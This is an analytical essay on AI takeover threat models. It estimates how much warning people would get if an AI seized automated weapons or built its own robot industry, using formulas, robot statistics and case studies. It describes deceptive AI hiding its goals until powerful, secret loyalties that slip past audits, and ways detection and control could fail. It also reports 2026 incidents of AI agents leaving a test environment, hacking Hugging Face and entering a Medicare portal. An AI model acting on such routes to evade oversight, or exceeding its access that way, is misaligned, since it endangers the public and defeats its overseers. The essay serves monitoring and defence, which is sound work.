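# How much warning would there be? An AI seizing existing weapons compared with an AI building new industry

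## The two routes and what counts as warning

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain lasting control over human society against people's will. Most takeover scenarios involve armed force at some point. An AI could acquire that force by taking control of existing weapons or by building new factories, robots and weapons of its own. The two routes would leave different traces at different times, so they would give people trying to stop the AI different amounts of warning.

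### Why a takeover would need force

Accounts of AI takeover usually start with misalignment, where an AI pursues goals other than the ones its makers intended. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes how this could become dangerous. Developers now correct a model by having people judge its behaviour and penalise what they dislike, which works only while the judges can recognise bad behaviour. A more capable system with its own goals might behave well during training and after release until it had enough power to stop pretending. By then it might have copied itself and compromised the systems meant to shut it down. The paper cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which just over half put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment from a failure to control advanced AI at 10% or more. These are opinions, and the likelihood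 of a takeover remains in dispute.

An AI would need some physical means to seize and hold territory. Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* describes powerful AI as having no physical body, though it could control existing tools and robots through a computer and could in theory design equipment for itself. Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes post, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, estimates how many copies of a human-level AI could run. If training the first one takes 10^30 computing operations and running a copy takes 10^14 operations per second, the computers used for training could then run about 300 million copies for a year. That is over a hundred times the active and reserve strength of the US armed forces. The inputs are rough, and Karnofsky chose them from within a wide range, but his argument depends only on the number of copies being very large.

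All those copies would run in data centres, and people could attack or switch off the few sites that hold most of the servers. Karnofsky concludes that the AIs would need an "AI headquarters", meaning property where they could safely run servers and factories and build military equipment.

Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, points out that AIs also need chips, electricity, buildings and repairs, most of which people still supply. She calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human had died. AIs that killed everyone before reaching that point would also destroy themselves. But she adds that AIs might take over and keep firm control while still relying on people for key physical work.

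An AI therefore needs force to prevent a shutdown and, separately, industry to sustain itself, and it could have the force years before the industry. This gap matters for warning because people who still run the power stations may keep some leverage over an AI that has already taken weapons, although Cotra's caveat means that nobody should count on it.

Some takeover scenarios involve no armed force, such as those that rely on engineered pathogens or on persuasion and legal manoeuvring. These have different warning signs.

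### Taking weapons that already exist

The seizure route means gaining armed force by taking control of existing weapons. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, published the fullest treatment of this route in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). The plotters in the report are people (heads of state, officers, executives of AI companies), but a misaligned AI could use the same mechanisms. The report also acknowledges that a plotter might unwittingly rely on a deceptively misaligned system, succeed for a while, and then lose power to it.

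Forethought describes three ways to seize control of an automated military. Its systems might answer to one person because the chain of command is badly designed. They might have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve the army that bought them while serving someone else. Or an attacker with far better hacking ability than everyone else might break into them. A hostile AI would fit most easily into the second and third, and in the second its own hidden goals would be the secret loyalty.

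One of the report's short fictional scenarios shows the hacking version. A government centralises AI development, and a small group around the president keeps the strongest hacking tools for itself. Meanwhile, the army replaces soldiers with robots. When the legislature resists him, the president breaks into a wide range of military systems at once, disables some and uses the rest to impose martial law. The story would change little if a misaligned AI with the same access took the president's place.

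All three ways depend on a state having already deployed autonomous weapons widely, though not in every unit, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that could keep the others from intervening. But in April 2025 Forethought judged that military systems were not autonomous or widespread enough for someone to carry out a coup by hacking them. Anyone watching this route will need to revisit that judgement as armies automate.

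### Building new ones

The buildup route means gaining armed force by building new factories, robots, power supply or weapons. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* argues that many routes to AI takeover depend on new physical infrastructure controlled by AI, so faster industrial growth would make an earlier takeover possible. In its forecast, growth would begin with AI systems directing human workers, perhaps raising physical output about tenfold without any new robots. Next would come factories where robots build more robots, at a pace set by how long the number of robots takes to double, and eventually very small machines.

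The coup report also illustrates this route. A company automates its AI research, then its other work, and replaces all its staff. It raises trillions of dollars and builds a huge base of factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to manufacture an army of tiny drones. The drones neutralise key military and government officials, and he declares himself acting head of state.

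The arsenal in such a scenario need not take up much space. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a drone the size of a big beetle takes up about 16 cubic centimetres, so ten billion of them, more than one for each person alive, would fill 160,000 cubic metres. A large aircraft hangar holds about 250,000. They infer that an actor could build such a force quickly and in secret. Their calculation supports only part of that inference, because it covers only storage. Ten billion drones also need batteries, motors and control circuits, and somebody has to mine and refine the materials, make the parts and ship them, or build machines that do.

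Published scenarios differ in which route they use, and several use both. Of the four military paths in the coup report, three are seizures and one is a buildup. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe both routes. An actor might take over an existing automated military, or a company at the technological frontier might build one from scratch very rapidly. Karnofsky's headquarters scenario is mainly a buildup, in which AIs earn money, buy property and add factories, but seizure could also occur in two ways. AIs that already operate drones for people could use them to defend a piece of territory, and AIs with an established headquarters could look for ways to take over human weapons. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, a misaligned AI secretly obtains infrastructure by working through people.

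### From preparation to action

Both routes run through the same chain of events, and a warning helps only if people reach the end of it in time.

1. **Preparation.** The AI, or people working for it, gain the access, money, sites or equipment that the attempt requires.
2. **First observable trace.** The activity leaves a signature, which is a physical, financial or digital trace that an outsider can observe. A new power line is one, and so is an odd login on a military network.
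3. **Recognition.** Someone sees the trace and treats it as a possible sign of a threat. This is easier if they have already chosen to track it. An indicator is a signature that someone has chosen to track because it changes the odds of a threat.
4. **Attribution.** Investigators establish who or what is behind the event.
5. **Decision.** People with the authority to act choose to do so.
6. **Effective action.** They cut the power, recover the weapons or stop the plant, and it works.

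Warning also depends on attribution, because people can see the effects of a coup without recognizing it as one. In another of the stories in the Forethought coup report, a head of state uses AI to carry out a devastating cyber attack on his own country's infrastructure. Everyone can see the damage, but a foreign power is blamed, and he invokes emergency powers to deal with it.

Two points on this timeline fix the amount of warning. The detection point is the moment, or the size of the buildup, at which an observer first notices it. The danger level is the capacity at which the AI could no longer be stopped. Warning time is the time between them:

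warning time = (moment the AI reaches the danger level) − (moment of detection)

Warning time is enough only if it exceeds the total time people need after detection to recognize the threat, attribute it, decide what to do and act. In a hypothetical case, analysts notice an unfamiliar factory complex twelve months before it reaches the danger level. They need three months to become suspicious, four to establish who controls it, four to get a decision and three to shut it down. This takes fourteen months, so they finish two months too late.

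A seizure also has a response window, which is the time afterwards during which people can still reverse it. If nobody noticed the preparation, the detection point is the seizure itself, and the response window is all the warning time there is. The same number of hours is much less useful then than before the seizure, when people could disconnect a system or refuse to deploy it with some inconvenience. Afterwards they have to take weapons back from whatever is using them, possibly over communication lines that the attacker also controls.

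### The claim to test

It is natural to assume that an AI would seize existing weapons suddenly and conspicuously, but build new industry slowly and visibly. Anyone who assumed this would focus almost entirely on reacting quickly to a seizure, and would trust that they would notice a hostile buildup in time.

Karnofsky compares a revolt by AIs to civil wars and revolutions, in which people quickly start fighting once they see a chance to win together. Coup plotters also tend to act conspicuously on purpose, because people are less likely to resist when success looks certain. Forethought writes in its coup report that assembling significant military force today is "inherently slow and visible".

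Forethought bases that last judgement on the fact that an army takes many people working over long periods, which makes secrecy virtually impossible, and the state would step in long before a private force could challenge it. It then argues that AI could remove this obstacle once machines can do both the design and the manufacturing. If robots do the work, there are no workers to talk. Buildings, electricity demand and shipments of material would remain, but the claim about slow, visible armies doesn't settle whether those would give enough warning.

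The claim is also weak at the start of the seizure route, because the preparation could take place almost entirely inside software. In one of Forethought's illustrations, the head of a national AI project has a secret loyalty built into the systems his project supplies to the armed forces, who test them rigorously, find nothing and deploy them. Outsiders notice only when combat robots surround the White House. The only part of the preparation they could have seen earlier is the army buying robots, which is a publicly funded policy and looks the same whoever the robots will obey.

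In 2025, Forethought believed that slipping such a loyalty into a prominent AI system unnoticed would be very difficult, and it expected detection methods to improve. It worries that tests could fail if auditors have weaker AI than the company they are auditing, or too little access to the model's internals and training data. So preparation could go unnoticed, depending on who has the better tools at the time.

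Karnofsky takes a position between these in his Cold Takes essay. Replying to people who expect to see a takeover coming, he guesses there would be some warning signs, such as scattered cases of AI systems caught stealing or exploiting security holes, but he doubts the world would stop using AI because of them. A population planning a revolt mostly avoids isolated, doomed attacks, so a run of small incidents, or a lull in them, would help little in predicting when a large one would come.

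A hostile industrial buildup may be perfectly visible but hard to recognize, because it can look like ordinary growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect automated industry to transform the world visibly, and they expect governments to press for it because a country that holds back would fall behind. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing her interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, describes the same pressure. Whoever first builds a robot economy run by superintelligent AI would gain unprecedented economic and military advantages, and Kokotajlo expects the default path from there to end in takeover. On this account, the factories go up because people want them, so an observer could count every new plant without learning whose purposes they serve.

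Ownership records may not help much either. Karnofsky notes that a headquarters that human allies had bought or rented would officially be human property, which could make it very hard for the authorities to detect the danger and respond. He also imagines a later stage when outsiders can tell that the AIs there are gathering resources and seeking autonomy, but not how large the threat is. By then the site might have enough destructive potential that governments would hesitate to attack it even after detecting it, as they now hesitate to attack many small countries.

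How slow the industrial route is depends on when observers start counting. Forethought worries that the company in its story could rapidly convert its industrial capacity into military force when challenged. The factories are visible while the company grows, but the drones appear only after the government has moved against it. Observers who count from the first drone get almost no warning, while those who count from the first factory get a great deal but have to explain how that factory differs from all the others being built in the same boom.

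## Estimating the warning time of each route

If an AI builds its own force, the warning lasts from when people notice the buildup until it has grown as large as the AI needs. Anyone can estimate this time from guesses about how much the buildup still has to grow when they notice it and how fast it grows. A seizure has no growth to measure, so its warning depends on the chance that someone notices the preparation and, if nobody does, on how long the attacker needs to make its hold permanent.

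### The formula for a buildup

Suppose a stock of robots keeps doubling at a steady pace. It reaches twice its original size after one doubling time, four times after two and eight times after three. To count the doublings between two sizes, divide the larger by the smaller and take the base-2 logarithm (log2), which is the number of times a person must double 1 to reach that ratio. Multiplying by the doubling time gives the warning time:

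warning time = doubling time × log2(danger level ÷ size at the detection point)

Nuclear inspectors work with a related figure, breakout time, which is how long a state would need to make the material for a bomb.

The time to spare is what remains of this after the delays for recognition, attribution, decision and action.

Suppose, hypothetically, that observers first notice a buildup when it reaches 10 times today's stock, and that it becomes unstoppable at 1,000 times. The stock grows 100-fold between those points, which takes log2(100), or about 6.6, doublings. Suppose also that people need nine months to respond, with three months to recognise and attribute the buildup, three to decide and three to act.

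| Doubling time | Warning time | Time to spare after a nine-month response | Latest detection point that leaves nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 6.6 years | 5.9 years | 595 times today's stock |
| Three months | 20 months | 11 months | 125 times today's stock |
| Two weeks | 93 days | None; people finish six months late | About a thousandth of today's stock |

With 6.6 doublings to go, a nine-month response is fast enough only if the doubling time is at least 41 days. So doubling times of one year and three months leave enough time to respond, but a doubling time of two weeks doesn't.

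In the last column, nine months contains three doublings if the buildup doubles every three months, so people must notice it before it reaches an eighth of the danger level. If it doubles every two weeks, nine months contains nearly 20 doublings, and people would have to notice something smaller than the stock that already exists. That is impossible however closely they watch, so the only remedy at that speed is to respond faster, within about three months.

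Better sensors add less warning time when growth is faster. Halving the size at which observers notice a buildup always adds one doubling of warning, which is a year in the slowest case and two weeks in the fastest. An error in the danger level also changes the warning by a fixed number of doublings. If the danger level were 100 times today's stock instead of 1,000 times, 3.3 doublings would remain. People would still have more than two and a half years to spare if the stock doubled every year, but only one month if it doubled every three months. An error in the doubling time matters more, because the warning time is proportional to it.

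### Today's stock of robots

A multiple of today's stock is meaningful only if the stock is specified. Factories had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026. They installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025. The federation, a trade body, expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

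Humanoid robots are far scarcer. The federation counted about 7,000 sales of full-size humanoids (taller than 140 cm) in 2025 (*Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, LiveNews.co.nz, 2026). Many of them were not doing productive work, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. Research institutions had bought some, companies were using others to generate training data for AI, and carmakers were running pilots with a few robots, or a few dozen, in each plant. The federation's count leaves out consumer humanoids and, more importantly for assessing armed force, military ones.

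Shipments have since risen quickly, though estimates differ. The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026) reports that another firm, Counterpoint Research, counted more than 22,000. According to TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026), the market researcher IDC found that China accounted for more than 19,000, or 77.9% of the world total, which implies about 24,400 worldwide. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites a Chinese industry alliance's claim of over 30,000 from Chinese vendors alone.

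The highest of these figures is about 1.6 times the lowest, or two-thirds of a doubling, even though analysts are openly trying to count the same machines. In the warning formula, that difference changes the warning time by eight months if the doubling time is one year and by nine days if it is two weeks. A rough count is therefore good enough for estimating warning time, but not for noticing that a few thousand robots had gone missing.

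The choice of stock matters much more. Ten times the industrial robots in operation is 50 million, and 1,000 times is 5 billion, more than one for every two people alive. Starting from the 7,000 humanoids sold in 2025, the same multiples are 70,000 and 7 million. Forecasters expect 50,000 to 90,000 humanoids to ship worldwide in 2026, so a secret fleet of 70,000 would equal about a year's output of the entire industry. By 2030, Smart Analytics Global expects shipments of half a million a year and Bank of America expects 1.2 million. The same fleet would then be between 6% and 14% of one year's sales. If observers can only notice a buildup once it reaches some share of the legitimate market, the size a fleet can reach unnoticed will grow with the market.

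Factories could not deliver millions of humanoid robots soon, even to a buyer with unlimited money. *How fast could robot production scale up*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, names high-precision reducers, the gear units inside robot joints, as the main shortage. Epoch estimates that the supply of reducers limits output to about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times production when it wrote. At that rate 7 million robots would take 14 years, although Epoch expects the limit to rise as suppliers respond. Demand may be the tighter limit for now. In IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*, Melonee Wise, who had just left the robot maker Agility Robotics, says that building the robots is arguably the easiest part of scaling up and that demand is the bigger problem.

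### How fast the stock could double

The stock of industrial robots has slightly more than doubled in seven years. Production can grow faster than the stock, and Epoch AI found that it doubles about every three years on average across the robot types it studied. Both rates come from an economy in which people build the robots. Estimated doubling times of a year or less assume that AI can do all human work, including physical work through machines, so that machines can make more machines without waiting for new workers.

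Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion*, written for Forethought, is one of the main sources for such estimates, though they call it a rough research note. They expect output to rise tenfold before any new robots are built, and counting only robots would miss this rise. The tenfold figure combines three guesses: constant expert advice could make workers about twice as productive, better-run firms could add a factor of three, and office workers moving into manual jobs could add another factor of two.

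For the stage when robots build robots, they estimate the starting speed in two ways. One compares the value a factory produces in a year with the value of the equipment inside it. A factory with a billion dollars' worth of machinery that makes another billion dollars' worth each year can in principle copy itself in a year. US manufacturing in 2022 added value equal to about half its physical capital, so at that rate it would take about two years to copy itself. They argue that tireless and very capable AI managers could cut this by a factor of two to four, and settle on a year or less.

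The other method is to calculate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at twice the average worker's pace would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. At a cost of about $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar think this is too fast, because a real expansion would require new factories instead of rented space in old ones, and rushing construction costs more. That raises the estimate to between one and two years. Removing the cost of human managers and engineers lowers it to about a year. They trust this method less than the factory comparison.

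The paper's main text concludes that the first doublings would take on the order of a year, but its appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years". A doubling time of three years would lengthen the warning in the worked example from 6.6 years to 20.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, reached a similar answer from much more detailed data in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He started with the US government's input-output tables, which record how much each of 398 sectors buys from every other, such as how much steel goes into a dollar's worth of machinery. He combined these with figures for how much equipment each sector needs and how quickly it wears out, then calculated the fastest rate at which the whole system could grow if it reinvested all its output. Economists call this the Von Neumann growth rate.

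In Binder's model, the economy would double every 1.1 years if labour were free and plants ran as they do now, or every six months if every machine ran every hour of the week. He then added factors that slow growth. Buying robots and computers to replace workers slows it only a little, because they are a small part of the total cost. Poorer ores, costlier energy and waiting for buildings to go up slow it more, and bring the doubling time to 1.2 years with plants staffed around the clock, or nine months with no stoppages. If people also consume part of the output, the range becomes 1.2 to 2.2 years.

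The agreement between Binder and Forethought is weaker support than it looks, because both estimates rest on the ratio of American output to American equipment, and Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder, among others, for suggesting the factory comparison. Binder adds a check that no single industry in the supply chain invalidates the result.

His estimate describes an economy already arranged for growth, with many steel mills and machine shops. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2 Transition Dynamics* starts from the actual US economy and lets it rearrange itself. Energy output, which he treats as the best single measure of the economy's size, takes about four years to double for the first time and about two more to double again. Machinery output doubles within months, and robots go from almost none to tens of millions within a few years. Someone tracking power stations would therefore measure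 a very different doubling time from someone counting robots in the same boom. In the worked example, the buildup is noticed at 10 times today's stock. The slow start is mostly over by then, so the slow start delays detection more than it lengthens the warning.

Faster estimates need more assumptions. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3 Going Faster* considers factories that drop everything that exists only for human workers, such as offices, and use cheaper machines that wear out sooner. Binder's central estimate is then a doubling every four to eight months. A reader replied with what he called a much cruder analysis, in which shrinking most machines fivefold would cut the doubling time to five weeks. For even faster doubling, the evidence is mostly biological. Davidson and Hadshar point out that fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, and they take days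 or weeks as the limit for robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse add duckweed, which can double its mass in under 48 hours. These comparisons show that such speeds are physically possible, but they are little evidence of when anyone could build a machine that reaches them.

Construction time limits how fast industry can grow. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, which is close to the best current practice, and most factories take one to two years. Binder shows that once the doubling time falls to about the length of the construction delay, making each machine more productive barely speeds growth. For industry to double every two weeks, factories, or something that replaces them, would have to start work within days of the first materials arriving.

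The one-year row of the worked example assumes existing production methods and an AI that can run them. The three-month row is somewhat faster than Binder's estimate for methods that people have already used, and it needs better technology. The two-week row is a possible later stage. Anyone setting up a watch today would do well to plan around the one-year row while checking for signs of a move to the three-month row.

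Several objections suggest that even the one-year figure is too short. The economists Jones and Tonetti model production as a chain with weak links. Every task is essential, so total output stays finite even if output of some tasks is unlimited. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, replies that workers freed by machines could move to the remaining tasks. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold, or about four doublings of the whole economy, before it ran short of workers. The objection matters even less for a hostile stock of robots that starts tiny, because it could grow 1,000-fold and still be a small part of the economy.

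Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* on the forum LessWrong raised other objections. One expected advanced chips to be the bottleneck, since chip plants are complex and slow to build. Binder answered that chips make up a small share of the capital, but said he had not studied the question in detail and might be missing a shortage hidden inside a larger sector. Another reader asked who would buy so much output. That objection is reasonable for ordinary growth but weak for a hostile buildup, where the builder wants the robots for itself.

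Energy may be a harder constraint to dismiss. A commenter on Forethought's post pointed out that solar panels have to generate as much energy as it took to make them before they can power any growth. Someone replied that this takes about a year with current panels, but that no law of physics requires it to take that long. That is true, but the constraint still applies in the near term. Binder's own figures for an economy that gave up fossil fuels imply doubling times of about a year and a half, not counting construction delays.

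The broadest objection came from someone who reposted Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, on a forum. They thought Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but shows "very little about its likelihood". This matters less for warning time, because monitoring has to work if the buildup happens, and its likelihood mainly affects how much to spend on monitoring.

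### When the formula fails

The formula assumes a constant doubling time from the detection point to the danger level, so it doesn't hold if growth speeds up. Products usually get cheaper to make as an industry makes more of them, and robots that cost half as much to build can multiply twice as fast. Davidson and Hadshar collected studies of how many doublings of production it takes to halve the cost. The economy as a whole took three doublings, chemicals took between one and ten, and computer chips, an outlier, took a fifth of one. The only figure for robots is one doubling, from the investment firm ARK Invest, which did not publish its raw data. Davidson and Hadshar guess that the number of robots will double one to five times before its growth rate doubles.

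That guess can go into the calculation. Let k be the number of doublings it takes for the growth rate to double, T the doubling time at today's stock, and d and D the detection point and danger level as multiples of today's stock. At s times today's stock, the doubling time has shrunk to T × s^(−1/k). Adding up the shrinking intervals gives:

warning time = T × (k ÷ ln 2) × (d^(−1/k) − D^(−1/k))

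With a one-year doubling time today, detection at 10 times and danger at 1,000 times, the warning falls from 6.6 years to 2.7 years if k is five, 19 months if k is three, and 52 days if k is one. If the doubling time stopped shrinking at one week, in line with Forethought's limit, the last figure would rise to 72 days. A nine-month response would finish about two years before the danger point if k is five, about ten months before it if k is three, and about seven months after it if k is one. Observers who measured the doubling time on the day of detection and assumed it would stay constant would overestimate their warning in all three cases.

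Buying finished goods also breaks the assumption, because a buyer with money doesn't have to wait for its own factories to multiply, and its stock can jump on the day of a delivery. If purchases are steady, the time remaining is the number of units still needed divided by the number arriving each month. A hypothetical buyer that needs 40,000 more robots and receives 5,000 a month will have them in eight months, whatever the industry's doubling time. The world's total output currently limits such purchases of humanoids, but that limit is rising.

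Outside investment can also speed up construction. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if returns were high enough, investors would put so much capital into robots that the stock could grow faster than its own earnings could fund, until the market was full. In Binder's transition model, total output would double in about five years if the US put 13% of its output, about what it now spends on buildings and equipment, into a fully automated sector. If it put in only 0.1%, doubling would take about 12 years. An investment 130 times smaller delays the doubling by only about seven years because the sector's growth compounds. Tracking large investments would therefore miss a small one that had been growing for a long time.

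The most dangerous failure is the conversion of civilian stock. In the worked example, the hostile AI might also control ordinary civilian robots amounting to 490 times today's stock, which nobody has counted as a threat. When observers notice its own 10 times today's stock, it could convert the civilian robots and reach 500 at once. Only one doubling would then remain before 1,000, so warning time would fall to a year, three months or two weeks. Only the one-year case allows for a nine-month response, with three months to spare. If the civilian fleet were 990 times today's stock, there would be no warning at all.

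Binder found that reusing existing equipment would shorten the first doubling of energy output by a few months at most. Most equipment is already in use making things people need, and most of the surplus is housing and shops. That result concerns growth, though, and converting a warehouse robot to violence may take only new instructions and a weapon. Anyone monitoring for a takeover should therefore count everything one controller could command, including machines doing harmless work. This raises the estimated size of the force at detection and makes the estimated warning time shorter and more accurate.

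### Two numbers for a seizure

A seizure needs a different calculation because the weapons already exist. One quantity is the chance of catching the preparation. Suppose that in any month there is a probability p that someone notices it and recognises what it is. The chance that nobody notices in one month is 1 − p, and over m months it is that number multiplied by itself m times:

chance of catching the preparation = 1 − (1 − p)^m

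If defenders had a hypothetical 10% chance of detecting an attacker's preparations each month, they would have a 47% chance of detecting them within six months and a 72% chance within a year. With a 2% monthly chance, the figures are 11% and 22%. An attacker that prepares faster gives defenders fewer chances to notice and less time to respond if they do.

The formula treats each month as an independent chance of detection, which can be badly misleading. If the preparation is a hidden loyalty in military software that the auditors' tests cannot reveal, the tests will fail in the twelfth month for the same reason as in the first. Suppose there is an even chance that the monitoring cannot detect the preparation, and a 10% monthly detection rate if it can. The chance of detection over a year is then 36%, and no length of preparation could raise it above 50%. The same problem makes the monthly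 rate hard to estimate from past detections, because people only learn about the attempts they caught.

People must also discover the preparation early enough to respond. If they need two months to find and disconnect the affected systems, a discovery in the last two months is too late, so the exponent should be the length of the preparation minus the response time. For a year's preparation with a 10% chance of discovery each month, the chance of discovering it in time falls from 72% to 65%. With a nine-month response, it falls to 27%.

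The other quantity is the response window, the time left after the overt act. Past coups are the nearest guide to its length. If the window is 48 hours, a nine-month procedure that copes easily with a slow buildup would be useless, and so would a three-month one, because neither could be finished in time.

Averaging the two quantities into one "expected warning time" would hide this. Suppose there is a 47% chance of catching the preparation with three months to go, and otherwise people have six hours. The average is about six weeks, but people would get either three months or six hours. A plan that takes six weeks would leave about half of the three months unused, and it could not be carried out in six hours.

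### The routes side by side

The table below uses the same hypothetical figures as the worked examples. For the seizure, these are a year of preparation and a 10% chance of detection each month.

| | Buildup route | Seizure route |
|---|---|---|
| What to estimate | A length of time | A probability before the act, and a length of time after it |
| Inputs | Doubling time, detection point, danger level | Monthly chance of detection, months of preparation, response window |
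| Result | 6.6 years, 20 months or 93 days | 72% chance of catching the preparation; otherwise hours or days |
| With a nine-month response | Survives at doubling times above 41 days | 27% chance of a useful discovery; no chance after the act |
| What changes the result most | The doubling time | Whether the monitoring can see this kind of preparation at all |
| When the estimate is too generous | Growth speeds up, the AI buys finished goods or converts civilian machines | The monitoring has a blind spot, or the preparation is short |

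The entries for the buildup are less certain than they look, because the formula starts at detection and assumes that somebody notices at 10 times today's stock. If observers overlook the site, or mistake it for an ordinary factory, until the buildup reaches 100 times today's stock, half of the 6.6 doublings have already passed. A careful estimate would attach a probability to each possible detection point, just as it does for each month of a seizure.

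The comparison also depends on the stage of industrial growth. When industry doubles once a year, a buildup gives far more warning than any seizure is likely to. If the doubling time is shorter than 55 days and 6.6 doublings are left, the buildup gives less warning than the year of preparation assumed for the seizure. A slowly prepared seizure could then give more warning than the buildup, provided someone can see the preparation.

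## Noticing a seizure before and as it happens

A seizure has a silent phase, in which the attacker gains access to weapons or the systems that command them, and an overt phase, in which it takes command of the weapons, moves them or uses them. People notice the use of weapons at once, which is mostly why seizures seem conspicuous. Movement is less noticeable, because armies move weapons every day and an observer has to know that a particular movement is wrong. A change of command may be invisible, because drones can stay parked in their hangars and show no sign of it until they ignore an order.

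Nobody has reported an AI seizing weapons, so the evidence comes from related cases: missing weapons and explosives, a long intrusion by a state's hackers, and AI agents that broke into computer systems in 2026. People took between about a day and a half and several years to discover these cases. The true delays could be longer, because the cases leave out losses and intrusions that nobody has found.

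### The silent phase

Volt Typhoon is a hacking group that US agencies link to the Chinese state. In February 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners warned that the group had kept a foothold in the networks of some critical infrastructure operators "for at least five years" (CISA, 2024).

That length of time implies that the chance of detection was very low. If defenders had a 10% chance of finding an intruder each month, the intruder would last five years about once in 560 attempts. At 2% a month, it would last that long 30% of the time. The group had many victims, and the longest intrusions are the ones that attract attention, so the figure doesn't describe a typical network. But the group kept access to several victims for that long, which suggests either that the monthly chance of detection was a few percent at most or that the victims' monitoring could not detect this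 kind of intruder at all.

According to Digital Watch's *Intelligence advisory*, the agencies inferred from the intruders' targets and behaviour that they were probably preparing to disrupt physical equipment in a crisis, rather than doing ordinary spying. The same kind of evidence is useful for weapons. An intruder who reads war plans may be a spy, but one who stays in the system that maintains or steers a fleet of drones gains little information and a good deal of potential control. Such access can indicate the intruder's purpose but not when, or whether, they will act, because a state can hold it for years as a precaution and never use it.

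The evidence on AI systems comes from two incidents involving agents, AI programs that carry out tasks with little human help. OpenAI's agents were probing Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools, for weaknesses as early as May 2026, according to *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal. The May activity and the July attack may have been unconnected, but anyone who had recognised the probing would have had nearly two months to prepare.

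The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, another Reuters report, dates the agent's attempt to leave its test environment to around 9 July. By that account, OpenAI took about 11 days to learn what its system had been doing, and by then the attack was over and somebody had alerted the FBI. The report relies partly on unnamed sources, and OpenAI said it contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them.

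So the victim knew about the attack before the developer did. This order would matter in a seizure, because the staff of an arms depot might notice a problem first, while only the developer could switch the AI off. Reuters' sources say the two companies first made contact on or around 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

In Australia the developer found out and the victim did not. An OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June in the United States, which was early on 19 June in Canberra. Emails and text messages released to parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in order, allow the delay to be split up:

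| Stage | Date in 2026 | Time since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 18 June | |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | By 12 August | Up to 55 days |
| OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 10 September | 29 days |
| Agency staff see the email | 11 September | Almost 36 hours |
| Staff confirm the vulnerability | 15 September | Four days |
| The prime minister's office hears of it | Nine days after the email | About four days |

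OpenAI found the breach by going back over billions of past agent runs. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that an official inquiry will ask why the government's own systems missed it. OpenAI said it spent the 29 days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Some checking is reasonable, since a mistaken accusation can do harm. But the checking took more than half as long as finding the breach, and better sensors would not have shortened it.

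Neither agent was seeking weapons, and OpenAI says it found no evidence that the Medicare agent reached patient records. A developer would presumably act faster if its agent had entered a missile base. But these are among the few measurements of how long people take to learn that an AI has gone somewhere it should not, and in both cases it took more than a week.

### Weapons that moved without anyone noticing

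On 30 August 2007 a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana with six nuclear warheads under one wing. Minot was sending old cruise missiles to Barksdale after removing their warheads, and everyone involved, including the pilots, believed that all 12 missiles on the aircraft were unarmed. The chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee said at a hearing that nobody had missed the warheads for over 36 hours (*Air Force Nuclear Security*, 2008).

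The mistake began with paperwork. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), by a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that staff had changed the plan for which missiles to send, but the documents crews used each day still listed the original ones. One of the two racks on the old list still had its warheads. Four groups should then have checked what the missiles contained: the crew that opened the store, the crew that towed the missiles, the aircraft's crew chief and the aircrew.

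All four failed. The navigator looked only at the harmless rack, under the right wing, according to DVIDS's *Air Force Relieves Commanders Involved in Nuclear Weapons Incident*, a US military news report. A deputy maintenance chief noticed that a rack's number was wrong but never told his supervisor. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call* reports that the missiles sat on the tarmac for nine hours after landing, until a Barksdale crew came to unload them on schedule, followed the procedure and found the warheads.

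The four groups' checks were not independent. Everyone believed the missiles were unarmed, and some crews did not think "verify" in their checklists meant they had to look. If the checks had been independent and each group had caught nine errors in ten, an armed rack would have got past all four once in 10,000 movements. A fifth group with the same belief would probably have changed little.

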